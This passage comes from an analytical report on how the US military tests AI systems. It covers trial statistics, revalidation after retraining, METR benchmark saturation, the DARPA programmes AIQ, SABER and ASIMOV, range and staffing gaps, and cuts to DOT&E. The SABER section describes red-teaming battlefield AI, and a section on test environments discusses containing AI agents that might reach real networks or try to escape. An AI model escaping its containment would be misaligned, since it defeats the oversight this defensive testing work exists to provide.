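The twelve conditions in the table might be three types of terrain in two seasons, by day and by night. If testers spread 299 trials across all of them, each condition gets about 25, and 25 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 11%. The software could be dangerous on winter nights and still pass. Testing each condition separately takes 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials, and the 95% confidence still applies to only one condition at a time. To be 95% confident about all twelve at once, testers need 546 trials per condition, or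 6,552 in total, using a simple correction.

If each flight past an ambulance cost a hypothetical $2,000, 299 trials would cost about $600,000 and 3,588 would cost about $7.2 million. Simulators can provide cheaper trials if testers can show that the results match those in the field.

All these figures assume independent trials that resemble real use. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but if they show one ambulance in one light from nearly one angle, they count as close to one trial. A test report that gives a large number of images but not the number of separate vehicles, places and days may rest on far less evidence than it seems to. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge in their assurance framework that testers can need more data than is feasible to collect. An assurance case for very rare failures will therefore need other protection as well, such as a rule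 that stops the software from proposing any vehicle with a red cross on it.

### Why retraining may void the result

The 299 trials are evidence about only one version of the model. Retraining adjusts parameters throughout the model, so adding footage of enemy trucks may change how it handles ambulances, even if the ambulance pictures stay the same. Kapusta and colleagues therefore make any declaration of assurance depend on revalidation, either periodically or after particular events.

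If the army retrained the model every month and repeated the full test each time, testing twelve conditions at the 1% level would take 43,056 trials a year and cost about $86 million at the same hypothetical price. To avoid that expense, the army would in practice retrain less often, test less, or look for a way to reuse the old evidence.

Replaying the recorded test flights to the new version is cheap and catches many mistakes, but the footage becomes a little more like training data each time the developer sees the results and adjusts the model. After enough rounds, the model may pass only because it has learned to handle the 299 ambulances in that footage.

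Testers could instead try to show that the new version rarely fails where the old one succeeded. Suppose they already have 95% confidence that the old version fails less than 1% of the time. They would need 598 comparisons on fresh footage, with no new failures, to show with 95% confidence that the update adds failures in less than 0.5% of cases. Together, the two results would show with at least 90% confidence that the new version fails less than 1.5% of the time. Testing the new version directly against the 1.5% limit would take only 199 trials without a failure, and would give 95% confidence.

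To run fewer trials, the army would need to know which behaviours the update cannot have changed. Engineers can often work this out for ordinary software by tracing which parts of the program depend on the part they edited. Neural networks usually can't be separated this way. Testers could also assume that two versions with similar training will behave similarly, but they would have to justify that assumption for rare failures, of which the test data contain almost no examples. Reusing evidence across versions is therefore a research gap, and mostly a knowledge gap.

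### A measure that the systems outgrew

A metric can also stop working because the systems get better. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. METR gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses the chosen probability.

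To locate that crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR tried to keep the suite hard enough by expanding it in January 2026 from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR described the larger suite as already "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

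The following month, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) quantified the problem. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves would cut the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. On 8 May, a little over three months after the suite was expanded, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The ordinary US defence budget cycle takes more than two years to deliver new money, so a military test suite for fast-improving models could be out of date before its funding arrives.

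Saturation is a smaller problem when a programme only has to meet a fixed standard. If the specification requires 70% recall and the drone software finds every launcher in a representative test, the software passes. Saturation matters more when officials want to rank competing models or find out the most a model can do, which they need to know before deciding how much freedom to give an AI agent.

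METR's results also show why repeated runs of the same task are not independent trials. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, but the last five runs add little information when the model always completes the task. The number of different tasks matters more than the number of runs for predicting performance on new tasks.

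METR does not report a time horizon at 99% reliability because doing so would require many more tasks and the results would be more sensitive to broken ones. If one task in 100 is broken, a perfect model appears to fail 1% of the time. Military testers have the same problem with labels, since they can't reliably measure a 1% failure rate if 1% of the labels are wrong.

### What has changed since 2023

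The Air Force has known about these problems for years. A 2023 National Academies study concluded that it lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigour it demands for other weapons. Federal News Network reported that the Air Force's test infrastructure was designed for physical weapons, and that other federal agencies faced similar difficulties. The National Academies credited the Air Force's strength in ordinary testing to what it had built up over 75 years, including designated test staff, dedicated organisations and sustained funding. They called for similar investment in AI, both immediate and sustained, covering test processes, staff, research and digital infrastructure, according to *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023).

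Since then, the rules for testing AI have advanced further than the methods. The Pentagon now has a manual and a guidebook, but its research and engineering office still describes the methods as emerging.

Progress on testing AI against attacks has been particularly slow. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors that assessment of AI-enabled battlefield systems "does not exist", referring to tests of their security against attacks on the AI. He was a programme manager launching a project to fill that gap, so he had a reason to describe it starkly. His employer, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, has three programmes that address gaps described in this section.

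### Guarantees: AIQ

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, when it will do it, and why. DARPA's *AIQ* page criticises current evaluation for giving AI systems quizzes like those for people, because there is no reason to expect the same answers after a simple rewording, let alone in real use. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes one group of teams working on the theory of guarantees and another on evaluation methods. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to lead the programme's testing, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

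An early AIQ-funded paper, *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), addresses the more modest problem of estimating a model's benchmark score without asking it every question. The method uses answers that other models have already given. It converts questions and answers into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are, then uses the scores of models that answer similar questions in similar ways to help predict the new model's score. Earlier methods compared only answers to identical questions, which wastes most of the data when testers have used different questions.

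On a set of 45 models and 16 tasks, the new method had an average error of 0.070 using one question per task, compared with 0.081 for scoring a model directly on eight questions. On a second set of 93 models and 18 tasks, the new method did worse than direct scoring when both used eight questions, with an error of 0.109 against 0.092, though a combination of methods reduced the error to 0.073.

An error of seven points is tolerable for choosing which models to test further, but far too large to support a claim about failure rates below 1%. Because the method predicts average scores, it can also miss a rare failure that leaves the average unchanged. It is still one of the more promising leads on retraining, because an old version of a model should be a very close neighbour of the new one. Helm and colleagues also state that if old answers carry no information about the score, no estimate built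 from them can beat a guess at the average.

### Attacks: SABER

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to build an exemplar red team that can attack military AI in realistic conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have fooled many AI systems, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. The risks to systems in the field therefore "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page.

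Bastian listed four things that the Pentagon lacked: adequate tools for red teams, tactics for using them in operations, a place to practise, and guidelines for accrediting the teams. The programme plans a nine-month exercise against a self-driving ground vehicle and another against an autonomous drone, with four experiments in each. Its main metric is the effectiveness of the red team, R:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

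P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A damaging, quick and cheap attack gives a high R. The programme's targets are for R to rise 10%, 20% and then 40% above its value in the first experiment.

Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, so that P is 0.5, while T is 0.4 and C is 0.3. With equal weights, R is 2.5. If the red team then halves its costs, R rises 14% to about 2.86, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The increase may be fair, since cheap attacks are more dangerous, but the army would need P, T and C separately to know how vulnerable its vehicle is.

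The definition for the drone also needs clarifying, because the slides give the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, this would make R fall as attacks become more damaging, so the programme presumably means the success rate.

SABER is supposed to last 24 months. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and more awards may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the work began with that contract, it would end in early 2028. No results seem to be public yet.

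### Ethics: ASIMOV

The Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme tries to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous weapon could cope with it. It had awarded seven contracts by December 2024, when its manager, T. J. Klausutis, told DARPA (2024), "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

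*REBAR*, the source of the earlier rule about video frames, probably belongs to this programme, because DARPA funded it and several of its researchers work at Kitware, another of the seven contractors. *REBAR* breaks five ethical principles down into 135 checks that a computer can run in a simulation, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each check has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on conditions such as fog, rain and altitude.

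Diller and colleagues tried this on a simple algorithm of their own that searches for targets from a simulated drone, in 215 configurations. The drone recognised vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy settings, and they concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. This shows the value of a metric linked to harm, since a programme that measured only mission success would have approved the drone. The problem was fairly easy to find, though, because the conditions they describe for engaging a target concern how reliably the drone has identified it and do not mention bystanders.

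A drone's score can rise when it fails a check. The score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the checks the drone passes, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of checks passed. In one worked example, a drone passes checks with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and scores 30. In the next run it fails the easiest check, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls from 100% to about 67%. Anyone who quoted only the score would report that the drone had improved.

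A check is also rated only as difficult as its easiest condition, so a flight in thick fog without rain counts as easy. This stops a drone from getting too much credit for a pass, but it counts some failures on hard flights as failures on easy ones.

Diller and colleagues acknowledge that building and updating the checks takes a lot of work by people who understand both robotics and the mission. A simulation cannot show whether the physical kill switch works, so some evidence still has to come from tests on real hardware.

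## Finding gaps in test ranges, simulators and data

A tester with a sound metric and a target number of trials still needs facilities and data to run them. For the drone software, these could include a snowy range, a simulator and footage that the developer has never seen. Even if they exist, they may be of little use to the programme, perhaps because the range has no free days or nobody has checked that the simulator's results hold in the field.

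### Auditing the facilities

An audit goes through the test methods in the table of claims and evidence and records five things about the facility that each one needs:

1. Whether the facility exists.
2. Whether an official has accredited it, meaning formally accepted it as good enough for this particular use.
3. Its throughput, which is the number of valid trials it can produce in a given time.
4. Its queue, which is how long a new programme must wait, or how much free time is left.
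5. The date of its next upgrade, and whether anyone has provided the money.

For the drone software, the audit might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Test method | Facility | Accredited for this use? | Throughput | Queue | Next upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flights over snow | One winter range | Yes | 25 valid trials a day | 8 free days this winter | Better tracking in 2029, funded |
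| Simulated flights over snow | A flight simulator | Only for training pilots | 10,000 flights a day | None | No date |
| Trials with officers | A mock command post | Yes | 10 officers a month | Five months | 2028, not funded |
| Repeat tests after retraining | A sealed store of footage | Yes | 5,000 scenes in all | None | New footage each summer |
| Trials of an agent version | None | No | None | Unknown | Nobody has proposed one |

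The third column of the table matters most for the simulator, because its 10,000 flights a day add nothing to the assurance case unless someone has shown that a vision model responds to its snow as it would to real snow. The same caution applies to real facilities. The Joint Simulation Environment, which DOT&E describes as a detailed, government-owned simulation for testing advanced aircraft, could be excellent for testing a fighter and still be no help with launchers under netting.

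George Rumford, who directs TRMC, told a House subcommittee that a hypersonic weapon programme might once have managed only one flight test a year (*Statement of Mr. George J. Rumford*, 2025). He said that TRMC now sends up components and materials on commercial space launches, so that developers can find faults before they risk a complete weapon.

Processing the data can also be the bottleneck. Rumford says validating and synchronising test data often takes weeks, but he hopes machine-learning software will reduce this to hours. If one team needed two weeks to process the data from each of the eight winter days in the table, the work would take 16 weeks.

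Upgrade dates need checking because the money can arrive late or come with conditions. The National Academies recommended exempting test modernisation projects from the usual spending benchmarks, or setting lower ones, for their first two years, because such projects tend to start slowly. A bill listed by BillSponsor would limit TRMC's money for containerised test instruments until a report appears on a common design for testing unmanned vessels.

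### Comparing the trials needed with the trials available

In the earlier ambulance example, the army needed 299 trials without a failure in each condition to show a failure rate below 1%. Suppose a range has one type of terrain, and the army wants to test there by day and by night, both in winter and in other seasons. That makes four conditions and 1,196 trials, half of them in winter. The range's figures below are illustrative.

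| | Whole year | Winter only |
|---|---|---|
| Working days | 250 | 60 |
| Days left after maintenance | 200 | 50 |
| Days left after bad weather | 160 | 32 |
| Days that other programmes have not booked | 40 | 8 |
| Valid trials, at 25 a day | 1,000 | 200 |
| Trials needed | 1,196 | 598 |
| Time needed | 1.2 years | 3 winters |

The range has more than enough days outside winter but only a third of the winter days that the programme needs. This appears in the annual total as a shortfall of only about a sixth, so an audit should calculate capacity separately for each condition that testers cannot create at will.

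Trials spread over three winters may also take too long to produce a meaningful result. If the developer retrains the model every month, the third winter's trials will test a version 24 updates newer than the one tested in the first. The army would have to freeze the model for more than two years or give up the claim.

It could also make a weaker claim. One winter gives 100 trials by day and 100 by night, and 100 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%. Stating the gap as a failure rate is probably more useful to a budget official than a number of missing days, because the official can ask whether getting from 3% to 1% is worth the money.

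If another programme gave up 16 of its winter days, the shortage would be a funding gap. The 398 missing trials would cost about $800,000 at the earlier hypothetical price of $2,000 each. If no programme will give up the days, the shortage is a capacity gap, and the army has to get more trials out of its eight days. Flying three drones at once past different ambulances would produce 75 trials a day, or 600 in eight days, which is just enough. But the range would need to track all three, keep them apart and find radio frequencies for them.

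Testers can also use simulation. The Army Test and Evaluation Command has digital models of its vehicle ranges, and its officials told GAO that they can run far more iterations on these than on the physical range, including in weather that the range doesn't have that day. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario, but calls for testers to compare simulations rigorously and continuously with physical results.

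Rare failures make that comparison difficult. Suppose the drone software does mark 1% of ambulances in snow as launchers. The 200 field trials from one winter would still have a 13% chance of containing no such failure (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A simulator that never reproduced the failure would then match the field results, and an official might accredit it for the claim it gets wrong. Testers can reduce this risk by comparing the model's confidence on matching real and simulated scenes, because every trial then gives them some information, not only the failures. They still need trials in real snow before they can trust the simulated snow.

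### What DOT&E says is missing

Outsiders usually cannot see a range's booking calendar, so official lists of missing resources are the natural place to look next. The law requires DOT&E to comment each year on the facilities available for operational and live-fire testing and on their level of funding. Those comments appear in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report published in March 2026.

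Most of the chapter is about missiles, aircraft, ships, satellites and electronic warfare. Three entries bear most directly on facilities for testing AI.

| What DOT&E wants | What it could do for the drone software | What DOT&E leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A credible synthetic range for autonomous systems | Test the real software, or the real flight computer, in simulated but realistic conditions | Who would build it, and how anyone would show that it is credible |
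| Test environments for several unmanned systems at once, with safe space, radio spectrum and instruments | Fly the three drones from the example above | How many systems, and at which ranges |
| Data infrastructure, and collection tools that work with any system | Process each day's results before the next test | How much data, and what existing tools lack |

DOT&E also wants autonomous systems to feed live data into a tool that combines real aircraft with simulated weapons, and mentions a need for staff who can analyse data from AI systems.

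The list is fairly good evidence that testers lack something, because DOT&E oversees tests across all the services and its staff see shortages that staff on a single programme would not. It is much weaker evidence of under-funding. The chapter's 42 entries are in no order of priority, and only one gives a sum of money. That entry concerns two ships that carry instruments for missile tests and are near the end of their lives. The Missile Defense Agency received $530 million in fiscal 2025, which will pay for one replacement and part of the other. Both replacements are due to be fully operational by fiscal 2031. DOT&E gives the money provided but not the total cost, so a reader cannot calculate a funding gap for any entry.

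Some entries that give no funding figure are still easy to check. DOT&E reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence community had validated. It also says that funding for a system-level missile defence simulation ended in fiscal 2024, though it still supports the need for one. An analyst can count the models again next year and look for the simulation in the budget. The entry on the synthetic range has no such detail, so it is harder to check for progress.

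In its fiscal 2022 report, DOT&E listed autonomous and AI-enabled systems among the areas where testing needed resources, and in its next-to-last report it again asked for better ranges and more staff in fields such as AI. The repetition could mean that the gap has stayed open, or that officials start each year from the previous year's text. The fiscal 2022 report also summarised the services' accounts of whether their own test resources were adequate, but DOT&E said it lacked the detail to validate them.

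The latest list also leaves unclear how much work is already under way. In May 2025 Rumford described efforts to combine live and simulated tests of drone swarms, and mobile test equipment that would give young companies easier access to military ranges. TRMC has had a project called "Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Test", to which Congress added $76.25 million in fiscal 2023, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023). The Air Force has a project to monitor and stop hundreds of autonomous vehicles during a test and to develop ways of testing AI. HigherGov's *Major T&E Investment*, a summary of the budget line, describes the money as funding to plan future projects, so the Air Force may not have the equipment yet. An analyst would have to subtract all this work from the need before calling multi-system testing under-funded.

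DOT&E also has an interest in the answer, because an office that oversees testing gains influence when there is more testing. But it also has a reason not to ask for more. In November 2025 the Secretary ordered the department to modernise test infrastructure and reduce test oversight, and the annual report presents DOT&E as a supporter of that reform. A director in this position might well leave out a complaint that sounded like an argument for slower fielding.

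### TRMC's plan and budget reviews

TRMC's list should be more useful than DOT&E's for finding funding gaps. The U.S. Code's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center* requires the Pentagon to complete a strategic plan for test resources at least every four fiscal years, and within a year of each new National Defense Strategy. The plan covers 30 years and is based on a review of funded and unfunded needs. It must itemise the upgrades needed and assess the funding they require, and TRMC must update it every year.

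TRMC also reviews budgets before they reach Congress. The services and defence agencies must send TRMC their proposed test budgets before sending them to the Comptroller. The director then certifies whether the budgets are adequate, and separately whether they give balanced support to the strategic plan. The deadline for fiscal 2028 would be 31 January 2027. The law then requires the Secretary to report to Congress by 31 March on any budget the director did not certify, and to say what he will do about it.

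A refusal to certify would be about the strongest public evidence of under-funding an outsider could get, because an expert office would have compared a budget with a need and found the budget too small. But neither the latest plan nor any certification result seems to be public. According to a note to the law, the requirements to send Congress the plan and the report on uncertified budgets ended on 31 December 2021. The note still appears in PolicyRisk's *Department of Defense Test Resource Management Center*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026.

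GAO nevertheless wrote in February 2026 that uncertified budgets must go to Congress. It was summarising the powers of three offices, which may explain the discrepancy. TRMC must still write the plan and review the budgets, so the documents should exist. An outsider could request them under freedom-of-information law, or ask a congressional committee whether it still receives them. Until someone gets an answer, the lack of a published refusal to certify is not evidence that the budgets were adequate.

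A certification would have limits even if TRMC published it. The law does not define "adequate", and a service's test budget could be adequate overall even if it included nothing for AI. A certification that arrived on the January deadline would also usually come after the White House had received the budget, probably too late to change much.

GAO focused mainly on the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who supervises TRMC but cannot certify research budgets. Officials in that office said they see only top-line figures and generally have less than two weeks to review them. GAO suggested that Congress give the office a certification power too, with TRMC's as a precedent. The services objected that this would cause delay and extra work. Congress was willing to give TRMC this power, but GAO gave no example of it changing a budget, so the precedent doesn't show that it works.

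TRMC has a more direct interest in large test budgets than DOT&E does, because it runs the department's central investment programme for test facilities and would spend some of the money its own plan recommends. It has also started running contests for industry. Its *Accelerating Capability Delivery to the Warfighter Through Experimentation and Test* describes one with $1.1 billion in prototype orders for cheap attack drones. TRMC may learn a good deal from the contests about what drone makers need from a range, but the contests probably also compete with other programmes for range time.

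The Pentagon may hold data on test costs, because a 2017 provision in the U.S. Code requires DOT&E, TRMC and the head of developmental testing to devise a consistent way of collecting estimated and actual costs. The provision applies only to major acquisition programmes, so the data would leave out much military AI.

The Defense Science Board, which gives the Pentagon independent technical advice, reached similar conclusions about infrastructure in two 2024 reports on testing, which GAO summarises. The May report covered digital engineering, the use of computer models throughout a system's design and testing. It found that the price of the tools keeps some programmes from using them and that the Pentagon has no common standards for representing environments and systems digitally. An Army model of a snowy range might therefore need expensive conversion before another service could use it.

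In the August report, the board recommended that the department reassess whether its test infrastructure will meet future needs and give test facilities higher priority in military construction decisions. It also wanted TRMC to speed up its system for managing test knowledge and to look at what commercial makers of self-driving vehicles and sensors could offer. A DOT&E official told GAO that the test community already knew about the issues in that report. This supports the board's diagnosis but also suggests that the board relied on much the same people as the official lists do.

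GAO's interviews suggest a funding gap that a list of facilities would not show. Air Force and Navy officials said that testers have no money of their own for digital tools and depend on programmes to pay for them. TRMC can pay for projects that are too large for one service, but only if they meet the needs of several. A tool that would help many small AI programmes within one service could therefore go unfunded, because it is too expensive for any single programme and meets only one service's needs.

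### Test data

Test data can be scarce even when the range has free days. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists realism, availability, analysis, security and adequacy among the problems with test data. An auditor can assess a dataset much like a range, by asking whether its mix of scenes suits the intended use, how many independent scenes it contains, who may use it, and when new scenes will be added. An existing dataset may be unavailable, for example because it is classified and the contractor's engineers have no clearance.

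Test footage also gets used up. To show that an update added few new failures, testers in the earlier example needed 598 comparisons on fresh footage. The hypothetical store of 5,000 scenes would last for eight updates, or eight months if the army retrained the model monthly. A full year would take 7,176 fresh scenes. The army could make the footage last longer by telling the developer only whether each version had passed, but the developer would then struggle to fix the failures. A budget that pays for a test collection only once will therefore leave a gap within a year.

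Testers have to pay for ground truth, a reliable record of what was where, as well as for recording the scenes. DOT&E wants investment in collecting data from several sources so that testers can reconstruct this record. Without it, people have to judge from the video whether a grey shape under a tree is a launcher, and recall then measures how far the software agrees with them. On a range, a satellite positioning device on each vehicle solves most of the problem.

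DOT&E also plans to draw on data from contractors' tests and from early use in the field. These sources could add a lot of data cheaply, but both have drawbacks for machine learning. The contractor may have trained the model on its own test footage, and in the field nobody knows how many launchers the software missed, because the enemy does not disclose their locations. Field data are better for checking precision, because reviewers can later examine what the software marked.

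### Isolated environments for AI agents

An AI agent needs a test environment that can contain it. With the tools it would have in service, it may be able to send messages, run code and query other systems, so a trial on a connected network could have real effects. Misconfigured civilian evaluations in 2026 let AI agents reach real organisations. A military agent might also have permission to order supplies or propose unit movements, and someone who receives an order from a test could mistake it for a real one.

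Range staff already deal with the physical version of this problem. The Air Force project on autonomy includes "soft and hard termination", presumably an instruction to stop and a forced end to the run. For a software agent, the equivalents would be an instruction to stop and a way of cutting its connections that it cannot override. An audit of such an environment should also establish:

- whether any route leads from the test network to a real one, including through software updates or a supplier's cloud service
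- whether all the accounts and passwords inside are fake
- whether somebody records the agent's actions from outside, where the agent cannot alter the record
- how long it takes to restore the environment, and the agent's memory, to the same starting state.

The last item determines throughput. If a reset takes a day, 299 trials take 299 days on one copy of the environment, or 30 days on ten copies. Testers cannot skip the reset, because an agent that remembers the previous trial is no longer taking the same test.

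Isolation makes realistic testing more expensive. An agent that chooses its own sources needs convincing ones to choose from, so testers have to build imitation databases, message traffic and other users. Otherwise they learn only how the agent behaves on an almost empty network. DOT&E asks for similar ranges for cyber operations, with neutral and hostile traffic, and suggests using digital copies of operational systems. Those facilities might also be able to host agents.

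None of the 42 entries in DOT&E's chapter, however, is for a test environment that can contain AI agents. The Pentagon may already have enough closed networks on its cyber ranges, or the need may be too new to be on the list. Before claiming a gap, an analyst should ask the people who run those networks whether anyone has tested their isolation against an agent trying to escape.

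## Finding gaps in test and evaluation staff

Available test-range days and new footage are of little use if nobody can design the trial or interpret the result. Claims about staff shortages are hard to judge because almost every office would like more people. A useful estimate takes each skill separately and compares the work that requires it with the staff who can do that work.

### Comparing the work with the people

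The estimate takes four steps.

1. List the test tasks that each AI programme needs this year, including repeat tests after updates. Most of them follow from the table of claims and evidence.
2. Estimate how many working days each task takes, by skill.
3. Count the people who have done that kind of task before, and the days they have available.
4. Subtract the days available from the days needed, first in total and then for each skill.

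In this example with invented figures, a test unit supports six programmes like the drone software. Each needs 400 days of specialist work a year, and each specialist has 200 days left after leave, training and administration.

| Skill | Typical task for the drone software | Days needed for six programmes | People needed | People in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Decide how many ambulance trials to run, and in which conditions | 360 | 1.8 | 4 |
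| Machine learning | Find out why recall falls over snow | 720 | 3.6 | 1 |
| Software integration | Connect the model to the drone, the video link and the recording equipment | 600 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Human factors | Run trials of whether officers notice false proposals | 300 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red-teaming | Try to fool the model with paint and netting | 420 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2,400 | 12.0 | 12 |

The unit is short of machine-learning specialists, even though it has the 12 people it needs in total. Its only specialist is available for 200 days a year, and each programme needs 120 days of this work, so the unit can finish it for one programme and part of a second. It also has about four more statisticians and software engineers than it needs.

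This unit needs training more than new posts. Training two of the statisticians to test machine-learning models would remove most of the largest shortage. But if the unit took on three more programmes, it would need 18 people, and retraining alone would not be enough.

Job titles are a poor guide to who can test AI systems. A statistician who has spent ten years on missile trials may not know that 300 frames of the same ambulance provide little more evidence than one trial. If someone has two skills, an analyst should split that person's working days between the skills to avoid double counting. The analyst should list contractors in a separate column, because an office can lose them within a week.

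Official figures for the last column are hard to find. DOT&E wrote in its latest annual report that testing AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics, and that cyber test teams need to know more about AI-based attack and defence. Its chapter on test resources gives no figures for how many people have these skills or how many are needed. It also does not mention human factors, although trials with officers depend on them.

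### The 2025 cut to DOT&E

The data on DOT&E's own staff are better. The office's action officers each follow a group of weapon programmes, review the test plans and assess the results. On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that did not help the department field weapons quickly. He put the office's senior executives on leave, appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, to run it, and gave it seven days to send layoff notices. He also ended all contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days.

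Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, but did not list the functions to be cut or explain how he calculated the saving. The staff cuts can account for very little of it. The office had 94 people, 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so cutting it to 45 removed 49 jobs. Even at $250,000 each, those jobs would have cost only about $12 million a year.

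Most of the saving therefore had to come from contracts. The office had spent much of its money on outside experts, especially at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that also manages the department's raw test data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200. These contractors had historically filled gaps in the staff's expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, a watchdog group that opposed the cut. A count of government employees alone would miss most of the people who stopped working for the office.

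Published accounts also differ on the starting number. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* gives 118 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's figures of 126 authorised civilian positions, of which 106 were filled. Going from 94 people to 45 is a cut of 52%, while going from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 is a cut of 76%. Both percentages are defensible, but neither shows which skills the office lost.

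### Were the functions redundant?

The Pentagon argued that the services already test their own weapons, and that the cut would remove redundancy, return DOT&E to the oversight role the law intended, and show more trust in the services. A former senior defence official partly agreed in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, saying that a smaller DOT&E was unlikely to make equipment less safe because the services run the tests and write the first evaluations. Lower testing standards would be more worrying, but the order did not seem to change them. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E's scope had grown and that scaling it back might make some sense. He thought the office added value but was also "burdensome".

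William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, replied that a service's own testers may lack the clout to get a fault fixed. DOT&E reports its findings to Congress, which makes them harder for a service to ignore. Robert Behler, who led DOT&E in the first Trump administration, doubted that about 30 people could do everything the law requires, especially the annual report. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, said the office would "unquestionably fail".

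Events have not confirmed the bleakest of these predictions. DOT&E released an annual report in January 2025 and the next in March 2026. By then the office had regained some staff, so Behler's doubts about 30 people were never fully tested. Publication also doesn't show how closely anyone examined the programmes in the report.

Senators from both parties objected to the cut. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, had questions about it and said it would amount to reversing congressional policy, CBS News reported. Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "reckless and damaging". Elizabeth Warren, another Democrat on the committee, argued in June 2025 that the cut could break the law and asked whether the internal study existed, according to her office's *Warren to Hegseth* (2025).

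Her question has some basis in federal law. The Secretary may not reduce planned civilian staffing without first analysing the effect on seven matters, including workload and readiness, as GAO explains in a separate review of defence workforce cuts. In a letter that October, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department had still not supplied an analysis (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). They also cited press reports that the cut was retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system, but offered no other evidence of this.

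Both sides can be right about the facts, because running a test and checking it are different jobs. One way to judge whether DOT&E's work is redundant would be to compare its past assessments with the services' own and count the serious disagreements. If the two nearly always agreed, DOT&E's assessments would add little beyond their deterrent effect. Neither side seems to have published such a count.

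The redundancy argument is probably weakest for AI. The services have decades-old methods for testing an established weapon such as a torpedo, but no comparable stock of methods for a model that changes every month. Zacharias conceded that the office did much that the law did not spell out, including outreach on new test technologies, for which he said the services lack the manpower. An order to eliminate everything non-statutory puts that sort of work at risk first. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished a directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

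### GAO's review

From January to June 2026, GAO audited the reorganisation at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It examined DOT&E's records of positions before and after the memorandum, interviewed officials in DOT&E, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's personnel service, and reviewed documents from IDA. It judged the staffing data reliable enough to describe the changes.

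GAO breaks down the authorised civilian positions by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (added here) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

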